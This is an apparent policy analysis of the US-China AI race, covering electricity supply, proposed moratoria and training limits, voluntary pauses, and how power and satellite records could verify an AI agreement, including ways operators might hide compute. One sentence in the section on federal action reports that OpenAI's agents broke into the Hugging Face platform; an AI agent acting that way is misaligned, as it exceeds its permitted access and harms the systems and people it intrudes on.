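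In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called chips the most important ingredient in AI development and urged tighter export controls, which would benefit Anthropic by restricting its Chinese competitors. Kaplan likewise described computing as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, in the same article that stressed algorithms. His claims about computing and algorithms are consistent if computing matters mainly because researchers use it to find better algorithms.

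### How fear of a rival changes behaviour

Comparisons with China are useful to companies that want faster approvals. In his letter, Lehane cites the "electron gap" in asking for quicker permits under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, and for exemptions from some environmental reviews. He also asks for tax credits for AI data centres, which would benefit OpenAI directly.

Some of his requests would save time without weakening any protection. For example, grid operators could face automatic penalties for late studies, and data centres that can reduce their demand could connect sooner. Others, such as shorter reviews of water pollution or exemptions for building on federal land, could leave officials less time to find problems. Many of the requests would do little to shorten the wait for transformers and turbines, although a large gap with China makes them all sound equally urgent.

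People use the same fear to argue against safety rules for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that such rules would affect the race too little to matter. The size of the American lead supports this, since a rule that used up 5% of American computing would reduce the lead from 7.2 times to about 6.8 times. The same reasoning would not apply to a rule that stopped training for a year.

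Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of this problem. In it, each team has a level of skill, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

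A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams hate losing to each other. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from doing so. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to stay behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses:

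$$s=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

A team with a large lead can therefore be careful, while two equal teams both give up safety entirely. The table shows how the average risk of disaster for two teams depends on what they know.

| What the teams know | Maximum skill 1, *e* = 1 | Maximum skill 2, *e* = 1 | Maximum skill 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 50% | 0% | 0% |
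| Their own skill | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information tends to increase the danger. In all three examples, teams that know nothing are the safest, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to gamble. Learning about the rival as well can increase or reduce the danger. It reduces the danger in the last column, where the teams are less averse to losing and the leader is often far enough ahead to choose full safety.

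Under the formula, a rival's power surplus could increase risk by making the lead look smaller. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% risk of disaster. If China's new power plants persuade both sides that the lead is only 0.3, the risk rises to 70%, even if the plants never power an AI chip. Electricity is especially likely to mislead people in this way because governments publish their power plant capacity, while companies often keep their chip numbers secret.

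The model depends on strong assumptions: there is a single winner, each team's skill is fixed, and the teams make one choice and can't reach an agreement. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the assumption of a single winner, arguing that AI has no clear finish line and that rivals can copy each advance. It notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. If second place is worth a lot, teams have less reason to take risks.

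Parrack questions whether safety always slows development. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a more careful company might have finished just as quickly. In the model, a team that gained speed from safety would choose as much safety as possible, even in a close race.

Because skill is fixed, the model also leaves out the way one country's building can provoke the other's. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described this in his work on arms races between the world wars. In his equations, *x* and *y* are the two countries' stocks of arms:

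$$\frac{dx}{dt}=ky-ax+g,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=lx-by+h$$

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's stock, *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own stock restrains it, and *g* and *h* represent what it would build anyway. If *kl* is smaller than *ab*, both stocks settle at a steady level. If *kl* is larger, each increase provokes a bigger one in response, and both stocks keep growing.

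Nobody has measured these numbers for AI, but *k* and *l* are probably above zero. Lehane justified a national target of 100 GW a year by pointing to China's 429 GW, and Lin Boqiang describes cheap power as a way to offset American chip controls. But most of China's power plants belong in *h*, because the country would have built them for its factories and cities without any AI race. If the United States treats these plants as a challenge and builds data centres in reply, China may see the data centres as a real threat and respond.

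## Could limits on electricity or data centres slow AI development?

If fear of a rival makes China and the United States build faster, a limit on building might slow them down. Slowing down has public support in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Some of the main proposals would restrict training or research rather than buildings and power plants, even though data centres look easy to limit because they are large, take years to build and already need permits.

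### A halt to construction

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate in March 2026. His office presents it as a pause in AI development to protect humanity, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would ban starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data centre in the United States from the day it became law. It covers any site that develops or runs AI "at scale", and any site above 20 MW with the dense or liquid-cooled racks that AI chips need.

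Existing sites could keep training models. The ban on upgrades matters because chips keep improving. Without it, the same electricity could support about 1.4 times more computing each year, once owners began replacing older chips.

Congress could end the moratorium only by passing a law that expressly lifted it. New laws would also have to require federal approval of AI products, share the gains from AI with workers, let communities reject data centres, and ensure that new centres create union jobs and don't raise electricity bills. Several of these conditions concern labour and energy policy, so the halt could continue long after Congress agreed on safety rules. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber.

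### A limit on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup>. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s to a registered, monitored site. Companies could keep running existing models on those chips.

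An electricity limit couldn't enforce a threshold as low as 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Colossus 2 could perform that many in about half an hour at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, and about 325 H100s could do it in three months. Chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 could do the same work in three months on only 0.3 MW, about as much power as a large supermarket uses. A 20 MW data centre could do sixty times as much in that time.

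Algorithms also improve. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the computing needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, so a fixed threshold would allow a more capable model every year. The draft therefore also restricts research on new training methods.

### Delays that companies choose

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It moved the start from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In the quoted essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to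 develop its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately uses the same model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the computing that companies use to make AI more capable.

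| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
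| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year to the rapid acceleration that automated research could cause | Larsen and Dean |

All the waiting-period estimates assume that the rule applies to every new model. The six-week delay has little effect because Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models and computers they already have. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The wait could well put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

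### Who could order a limit, and who could lift it

The timings in this table are rough judgements based on how each government has acted before.

| | China | UAE | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop new data centres? | The central government, through provinces and state grid companies | The president, through state-controlled companies; or Washington, by refusing chip licences | Congress, or many states and towns separately |
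| How soon would it bind? | Within weeks | Within days | On the day a law took effect, after months or years of debate |
| Who could restart construction? | The central government, by another directive | The president, if Washington still licensed the chips | Congress, by another law |
| Who could limit training? | The central government, by ordering companies to stop | The government, by ordering sites on its territory to stop | Congress, or the president under an international agreement |
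| Could a company delay on its own? | Yes, but the state could press it to continue | G42 would need its ruling-family chairman to agree | Yes, and it could resume whenever it liked |

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a good test of whether a government directive can limit computing, because mining, like AI, fills warehouses with specialised chips that run day and night. In spring 2021 China had a little under half of the world's bitcoin mining, according to Cambridge University's estimates. Beijing called for a crackdown in May, provinces ordered miners to shut down, and by July China's measured share was zero. By September it was back to about a fifth, as miners had hidden their locations or restarted. A large AI site would be much harder to hide, but local officials would have similar reasons not to enforce a ban.

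The Chinese government can also lift a ban as easily as it imposes one, and it has much stronger reasons to want AI than bitcoin. During a ban, state companies would keep building power plants and power lines for factories and cities, so the electricity would be available as soon as the government lifted it.

The UAE has so few large AI sites that its president could stop them by contacting a few people. The state would lose money because its electricity-buying company would still have to pay for the new gas plant. The state would also have to settle with OpenAI, Oracle and its other foreign partners. The United States could impose a halt without the UAE's consent by refusing to license more chip exports, and could lift it just as easily.

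In the United States, a construction halt would need an act of Congress or many local refusals like those of November 2026. Owners of half-finished sites would sue for compensation, and the courts could take years to decide. But a law, once passed, could last a long time. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. It still hasn't, and the ban remains in force fifty years later. The Sanders bill also ties the end of its moratorium to decisions that Congress might never make.

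An international agreement might be easier to leave than a domestic law. Scher and colleagues cite American treaties with Moscow on missile defence and medium-range missiles as precedents for parts of their MIRI draft. Both treaties ended after a US president withdrew, in 2002 and 2019, without a vote in Congress. Under the draft, the United States and China could each veto changes to the rules, but neither could use its veto to stop the other from leaving.

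The federal government can act faster on products than on construction. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, writes that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks the most promising routes to a slowdown within a year are action by the companies and a California law or executive order. He expects federal action only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

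### Leakage

Leakage occurs when an activity restricted in one place moves to another. The bitcoin ban caused a lot of leakage, as miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. The world's total mining power halved but recovered by about the end of the year.

Suppose an American moratorium prevents 16 GW of new data centres in a year, and other countries build 6 GW more in response. The leakage rate is 6/16, or 38%, and the world builds 10 GW less. A rule covering only American data centres could leak heavily, because Gulf governments would welcome the projects and a training run can take place almost anywhere. A ban in a single county leaks even more easily, because the developer can move to the next county.

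The Sanders bill tries to keep AI computing from moving abroad by banning exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws on AI products, workers and data centres. Hardly any country would qualify at first, so even allies such as Britain and Japan would lose access. American export rules already apply to advanced chips made in Taiwan with American technology, so the ban could cover most of the world's supply. China would still have its own chips, but Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The ban would therefore limit the shift abroad for several years. Without it, chips that American developers could no longer install would go to foreign buyers with enough electricity to run them.

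Some leakage would happen inside the United States, because AI laboratories could rent capacity from other users if construction stopped. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic has already rented all of xAI's existing Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

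### Overhang

A pause can also build up an overhang, which is unused capacity that people can switch on quickly when the pause ends. The power of the largest AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If a country's AI capacity grew at that rate, a one-year halt would forgo a factor of

$$2^{12/10}\approx 2.3$$

A country that started with 10 GW would still have 10 GW at the end of the year instead of 23 GW. But companies may go on building power plants and making chips in the meantime. If a share *f* of the missing 13 GW is ready to run when the halt ends, capacity immediately rises to 10 + 13*f* GW. The delay that remains, in months, is

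$$d=10\,\log_2\frac{2.3}{1+1.3f}$$

| Share of the missing capacity that is ready | Capacity just after the halt (GW) | Delay that remains (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 12 |
| 25% | 13 | 8 |
| 50% | 16 | 5 |
| 75% | 20 | 2 |
| 100% | 23 | 0 |

If half the capacity missed during a year-long halt is ready when the halt ends, the country is delayed by only about five months. This assumes that capacity doubles every ten months, which is the rate for record-breaking sites. BloombergNEF's forecast implies that the total power of all American data centres will grow by about 20% a year. At that rate, a one-year halt would leave total power lower by a factor of only 1.2.

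The share that is ready when a halt ends depends on what the halt covers. Power plants and chips are no use without a building, and fitting one out takes about five months after the roof is on. A ban on construction would delay the restart, while a ban on using finished sites would let nearly everything start at once. The MIRI agreement would create the largest overhang, because companies could keep buying chips to run existing models and then use them for training on the day the agreement ended. Scher and colleagues accept this risk. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed the chips and their supply chain, but they chose a milder plan to preserve the benefits of today's AI.

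Cost also limits the overhang. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and networking for 13 GW would cost about $340 billion, and they would lose tens of billions of dollars in value before anyone used them. Private companies might accept that cost if a halt had a fixed end date, but they would cancel most orders if it were open-ended, as in the Sanders bill. Chinese state companies could better afford to keep building.

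wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects the opposite of an overhang. On this view, AI depends on investment momentum, so a pause would frighten investors away and leave only the slow improvement of chips. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks that stopping and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers an adjustable speed. A long, open-ended halt could well cause a lasting slump in the United States, but it's hard to see one year with a known end date doing so while demand for computing exceeds supply.

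Research creates a second kind of overhang. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) warns that algorithms keep improving while companies wait to train, so the next run starts from a better position. Suppose power stops growing for a year but algorithms improve threefold. Effective computing, meaning hardware multiplied by the gain from algorithms, then grows threefold instead of 6.9-fold. Counted in doublings, the halt removes about 43% of the year's growth. If algorithms improve sixfold, it removes about a third. The loss would be larger if researchers need ever more computing to find better algorithms, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model.

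### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

*Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, notes that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If American training stopped completely, the United States would soon lose its lead over China. Amodei writes that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. An agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before another country or company caught up.

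An American pause would probably slow China as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train on and less advanced algorithms to steal. If Chinese progress slowed by half during the pause, a seven-month American lead would last fourteen months. Nobody has measured how much it would slow.

A halt to new data centres would be much milder than a halt to training. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. If American capacity stood still while China's kept growing at its recent rate of 2.2 times a year, the American lead would fall to 3.3 to one after one year and disappear after two and a half. But China can't make enough chips to sustain that rate. If it added only Huawei's 2026 output to its existing capacity, equivalent to about 4 million Nvidia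 H100 chips, the American lead would still be almost six to one.

Chip exports could quickly narrow the American lead in computing capacity. Nvidia will make chips equivalent to about 23 million H100s in 2026. If American data centres couldn't install them and a fifth went to China, China's computing capacity would more than double. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing capacity as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. It would add 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much with open sales of advanced chips. How a one-year moratorium would affect the American lead therefore depends much more on chip controls than on China's power plants.

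Amodei draws a similar conclusion. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises him as saying that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills, including one on chip security. Lifland thinks that isn't enough, because learning to make superintelligent AI safe would take many years. He would pause AI research now to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

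If export controls hold, a one-year halt to building new data centres in the United States is unlikely to put China ahead in AI. China could take the lead if the United States stopped training AI models for a year, and halting either activity for several years would be very risky without China's agreement.

### Are power shortages already a useful brake?

An electricity shortage slows AI development without any new law. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a severe shortage could delay American AI progress by about five months for every year it lasted. This is longer than the delay from Anthropic's voluntary steps in the AI Futures Project's model, although the two models measure different things.

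An electricity shortage affects all users, including factories, hospitals and ordinary cloud services, and the leading AI companies can outbid most of them. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, despite long waits for grid connections. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity by then. Even if the world's total stopped growing, the two could in principle grow fivefold by taking capacity from others. Smaller companies and university researchers, including those who study AI safety, would lose access first.

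A shortage also does not reliably prevent dangerous training. At the same 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two days, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than that. The shortage also eases when transformers and turbines arrive, whether or not AI has become safer by then.

The cap Larsen and Dean propose is much more precise. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its computing and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Its data centres could use as much electricity as before. A company that is merely short of power has no reason to make the same choice and could cut its safety research instead.

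## Could electricity records help to check an agreement?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to check that the other was complying. Electricity records could help them find large data centres and check a ban on building more. The records are much weaker evidence of how much computing a site does, or whether it trains models or serves users.

### Why large sites are hard to hide

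Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the site has to move outdoors. A 500 MW site gives off as much heat as 250,000 two-kilowatt heaters, so it needs rows of chillers or cooling towers. Epoch AI looks for this cooling equipment together with rows of backup generators and a substation, where the high-voltage power line ends. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

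The visible signs can be misleading. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips. In China, substations are often inside a building, so only the cables are visible.

Small sites are much harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites only down to about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s. An image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A 1 MW site uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container. Even for sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, they can't rule out that some have been deliberately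 concealed.

The treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would cover any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and no electricity record could pick out a cluster that small. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so 16 would draw 21 kW, about as much as 17 American homes.

### What each kind of record can show

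| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, building progress and cooling capacity | They can't show the chips inside |
| Permits | Planned buildings, generators and gas turbines | Plans change, and many governments don't publish permits |
| Grid meters | Electricity the site takes from the grid | They miss on-site power |
| Utility contracts | Reserved capacity and when it is due | A site may use much less than it reserves |
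| Inspections | Chip types and numbers | They need the host government's consent |

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images on two known sites. One was Khazna's data centre in Ajman, where the company announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures", its announcement was months early. Images like these would be good evidence of whether a country had stopped building data centres.

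An October 2025 image of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis showed a new substation about the same size as one the local utility had rated at 150 MW. The utility's plans from May 2025 confirmed that the new substation would supply about 150 MW. The image also showed 12 gas turbines, fewer than the 15 that xAI's permit allowed.

The Federation is less confident that analysts could find an unknown site from images alone. Ordinary images of a building change little once it is finished, but thermal images might show whether it is running. A satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish heat sources 3.5 metres across.

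Epoch AI's database shows how much outsiders can learn without inspectors. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, and the estimate has since reached 46%. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 MW. Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports and existing databases, so it would probably miss a much larger share of sites a government was trying to hide.

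### From megawatts to computing

Suppose a trusted meter shows that a site draws 500 MW on average. Its computing capacity in H100e is

$$N=\frac{P}{u\,o}\,k$$

where *P* is the average draw, *u* is the share of the site's power capacity in use, *o* is the overhead for cooling and electrical losses, and *k* is the H100e per megawatt of IT power. The table assumes an overhead of 1.2 and takes *k* from three real sites.

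| Chips like those at | H100e per MW | Capacity if the site runs at 80% | Capacity if it runs at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 476 | 248,000 | 331,000 |
| Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* | 840 | 437,000 | 583,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,175 | 612,000 | 816,000 |

The same meter reading could therefore correspond to as few as 248,000 or as many as 816,000 H100e. If cooling and losses add 50% instead of 20%, the lowest figure falls to 199,000, less than a quarter of the highest. Chip type alone changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5, and usage by a factor of only 1.3, so purchase records or a single look inside the building would improve the estimate much more than a better meter.

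Estimates of a company's computing capacity span a wide range even when the company discloses its power capacity. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to between 1.25 million and 2.19 million H100 equivalents.

An operator could also hide work from a perfectly accurate meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. The energy the chip uses for each operation depends partly on the numbers it multiplies. An operator could do its declared work with numbers that need little energy, then spend the savings on hidden work. The most it could hide, as a multiple of the chip's full capacity for declared work, is

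$$\beta=\min\left(h\,\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{r_c}+\frac{\Delta P}{r_cF},\ 2(1-h)\right)$$

Here *h* is the share of that capacity that the declared work uses. Each declared operation takes between *r*<sub>min</sub> = 1.10 and *r*<sub>max</sub> = 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and each hidden one takes *r*<sub>c</sub> = 0.51 picojoules. The uncertainty in the chip's background power, Δ*P*, is 41.2 watts, and its peak speed, *F*, is 312 trillion operations per second. The first term is the hidden work that the spare energy allows, and the second is the hidden work that fits in the remaining time. The factor of 2 accounts for the hidden work's 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast as the declared 16-bit work.

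The worst case is *h* = 0.42, when both terms are about 1.16. The hidden operations that the meter can't rule out then outnumber those the chip could do if it spent all its time on declared work. This limit overstates the danger, because the hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros and compute nothing useful. In real tests, the most that Kimpson and colleagues hid was 0.41.

Inspectors could reduce the bound to 0.059 by rerunning the declared work on their own chips and assuming that the hidden work resembles a real language model. But they would also have to know how fast the operator's chips were running, and nobody has a reliable way to check that yet. Without that information, the bound stays at about 1 even if inspectors rerun the work.

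### Training a model or serving users

A monthly electricity total gives little information about what the chips were doing. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training and half for inference. It could have moved a lot of capacity from one to the other without much change in its electricity use.

Power readings taken at shorter intervals are more promising. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then slow down while they exchange results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. Inference has a less regular pattern because users' requests keep changing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

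Inspectors are more likely to get a meter on a building's main supply than a probe on each chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether such a meter could reveal hidden training, using a method adapted from sonar that follows a rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute samples, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a hidden run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Utilities usually bill from readings 15 minutes or an hour apart, so their existing records could not be used for this.

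The best disguise was to vary the amount of work between exchanges. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring still detected 87% of the runs. In a small experiment, the disguised run also needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

The detection tests used only simulated power data, so the method may work less well in real data centres. Some inference jobs also draw power in a regular rhythm and could set off false alarms. Batteries could hide training's rhythm from a meter on the main supply, though a second meter between the batteries and the chips would still detect it. The method also cannot reliably tell a small, permitted training run from a large, banned one, so it would suit an agreement that restricted whole sites to inference better than one that limited the size of each run.

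### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also divide a training run among several data centres. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* described how to divide a 10 GW run. Its detailed example uses 23 sites, each near an American gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, which a 4,800 km fibre network would connect.

Each site would process part of the data and then combine its results with those from the other sites. In the example, the sites would make 1.8 million of these exchanges in 100 days, or one every 4.8 seconds. A signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel around the network, and sending the results would take about 200 milliseconds more. Even if the chips were idle during each exchange, the run would last only about five days longer. The network would cost $410 million, roughly 0.1% of the cost of 10 GW of data centres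 at Epoch AI's current prices.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Google and others are already building linked gigawatt-scale sites. Satellites could easily find sites that large, but a rule applied to each site separately could miss a training run spread across several of them.

Smaller runs would be harder to trace. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, about 29,000 H100s could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. Those chips would fit in three 10 MW sites, each near the limit of what satellites can detect. An agreement would therefore have to add together all the sites that share work, as the American rule on chip rentals does.

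In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about tracking decentralized training runs are overstated, because only about a dozen companies own the data centres. Their argument is more reassuring about companies that report their sites than about a government that wants to hide some.

### Who holds the records

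China's two main grid companies could probably list almost every customer in the country that draws a steady 10 MW. But the government that inspectors would be checking owns both companies and could order them to leave a site off the list. Inspectors would have few public records to compare the list with. Epoch AI used regulatory filings to study Google's Omaha site but had none for Horinger.

American records are spread among utilities, state regulators, air-quality agencies, courts and investor filings. Nobody has a complete list, but a false account would be hard to keep consistent across so many separate sources. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared three estimates of the power available to the computers at Colossus 2: at least 830 MW based on a stock-market filing, about 850 MW based on the cooling equipment and about 900 MW based on the gas turbines. But utilities usually keep customers'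 meter readings confidential, so foreign inspectors would need permission to see them.

In Abu Dhabi, a few state-controlled companies hold most of the records, which creates the same problem of trust as in China. But the United States already attaches reporting requirements to its chip licences and could demand meter readings before approving more chips. It has no such influence over Chinese sites that use Huawei's chips.

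On-site power makes grid records less useful in all three systems. In May 2025, the first Colossus site drew 150 MW from the grid, less than half of what its gas turbines could produce. A gas plant leaves other evidence, such as air permits and pipeline deliveries, and a large solar plant is easy to see from above. A nuclear reactor would be harder to trace. Scher and Thiergart point out that some aircraft carriers have reactors that can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that off-grid sites will look less suspicious as more companies generate their own power.

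### What to add to power data

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for checking an AI agreement, five of which include power monitoring. Most focus more on sites that governments already know about than on finding hidden ones or tracking new chips.

Electricity and chip records are much stronger evidence together than either is alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million. If those were all H100s, they would need about 1.3 GW, far too much to hide in one place, so their owners would have to divide them among about a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

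Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. This is practical because a few companies make almost all the advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would also need access to SMIC and China's memory factories, or Huawei's chips would be missing from the count.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose checking registered sites with a combination of power readings, inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, network measurements and reruns of declared work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also propose checking for hidden rooms and asking suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment who bought it. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could reveal sites that produce little physical evidence.

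If inspectors still couldn't tell what a site was doing, they could have its power cut off. Meters on every power supply, including any on-site generators, could then confirm that the site stayed off, which is much easier than working out what a running site is computing.
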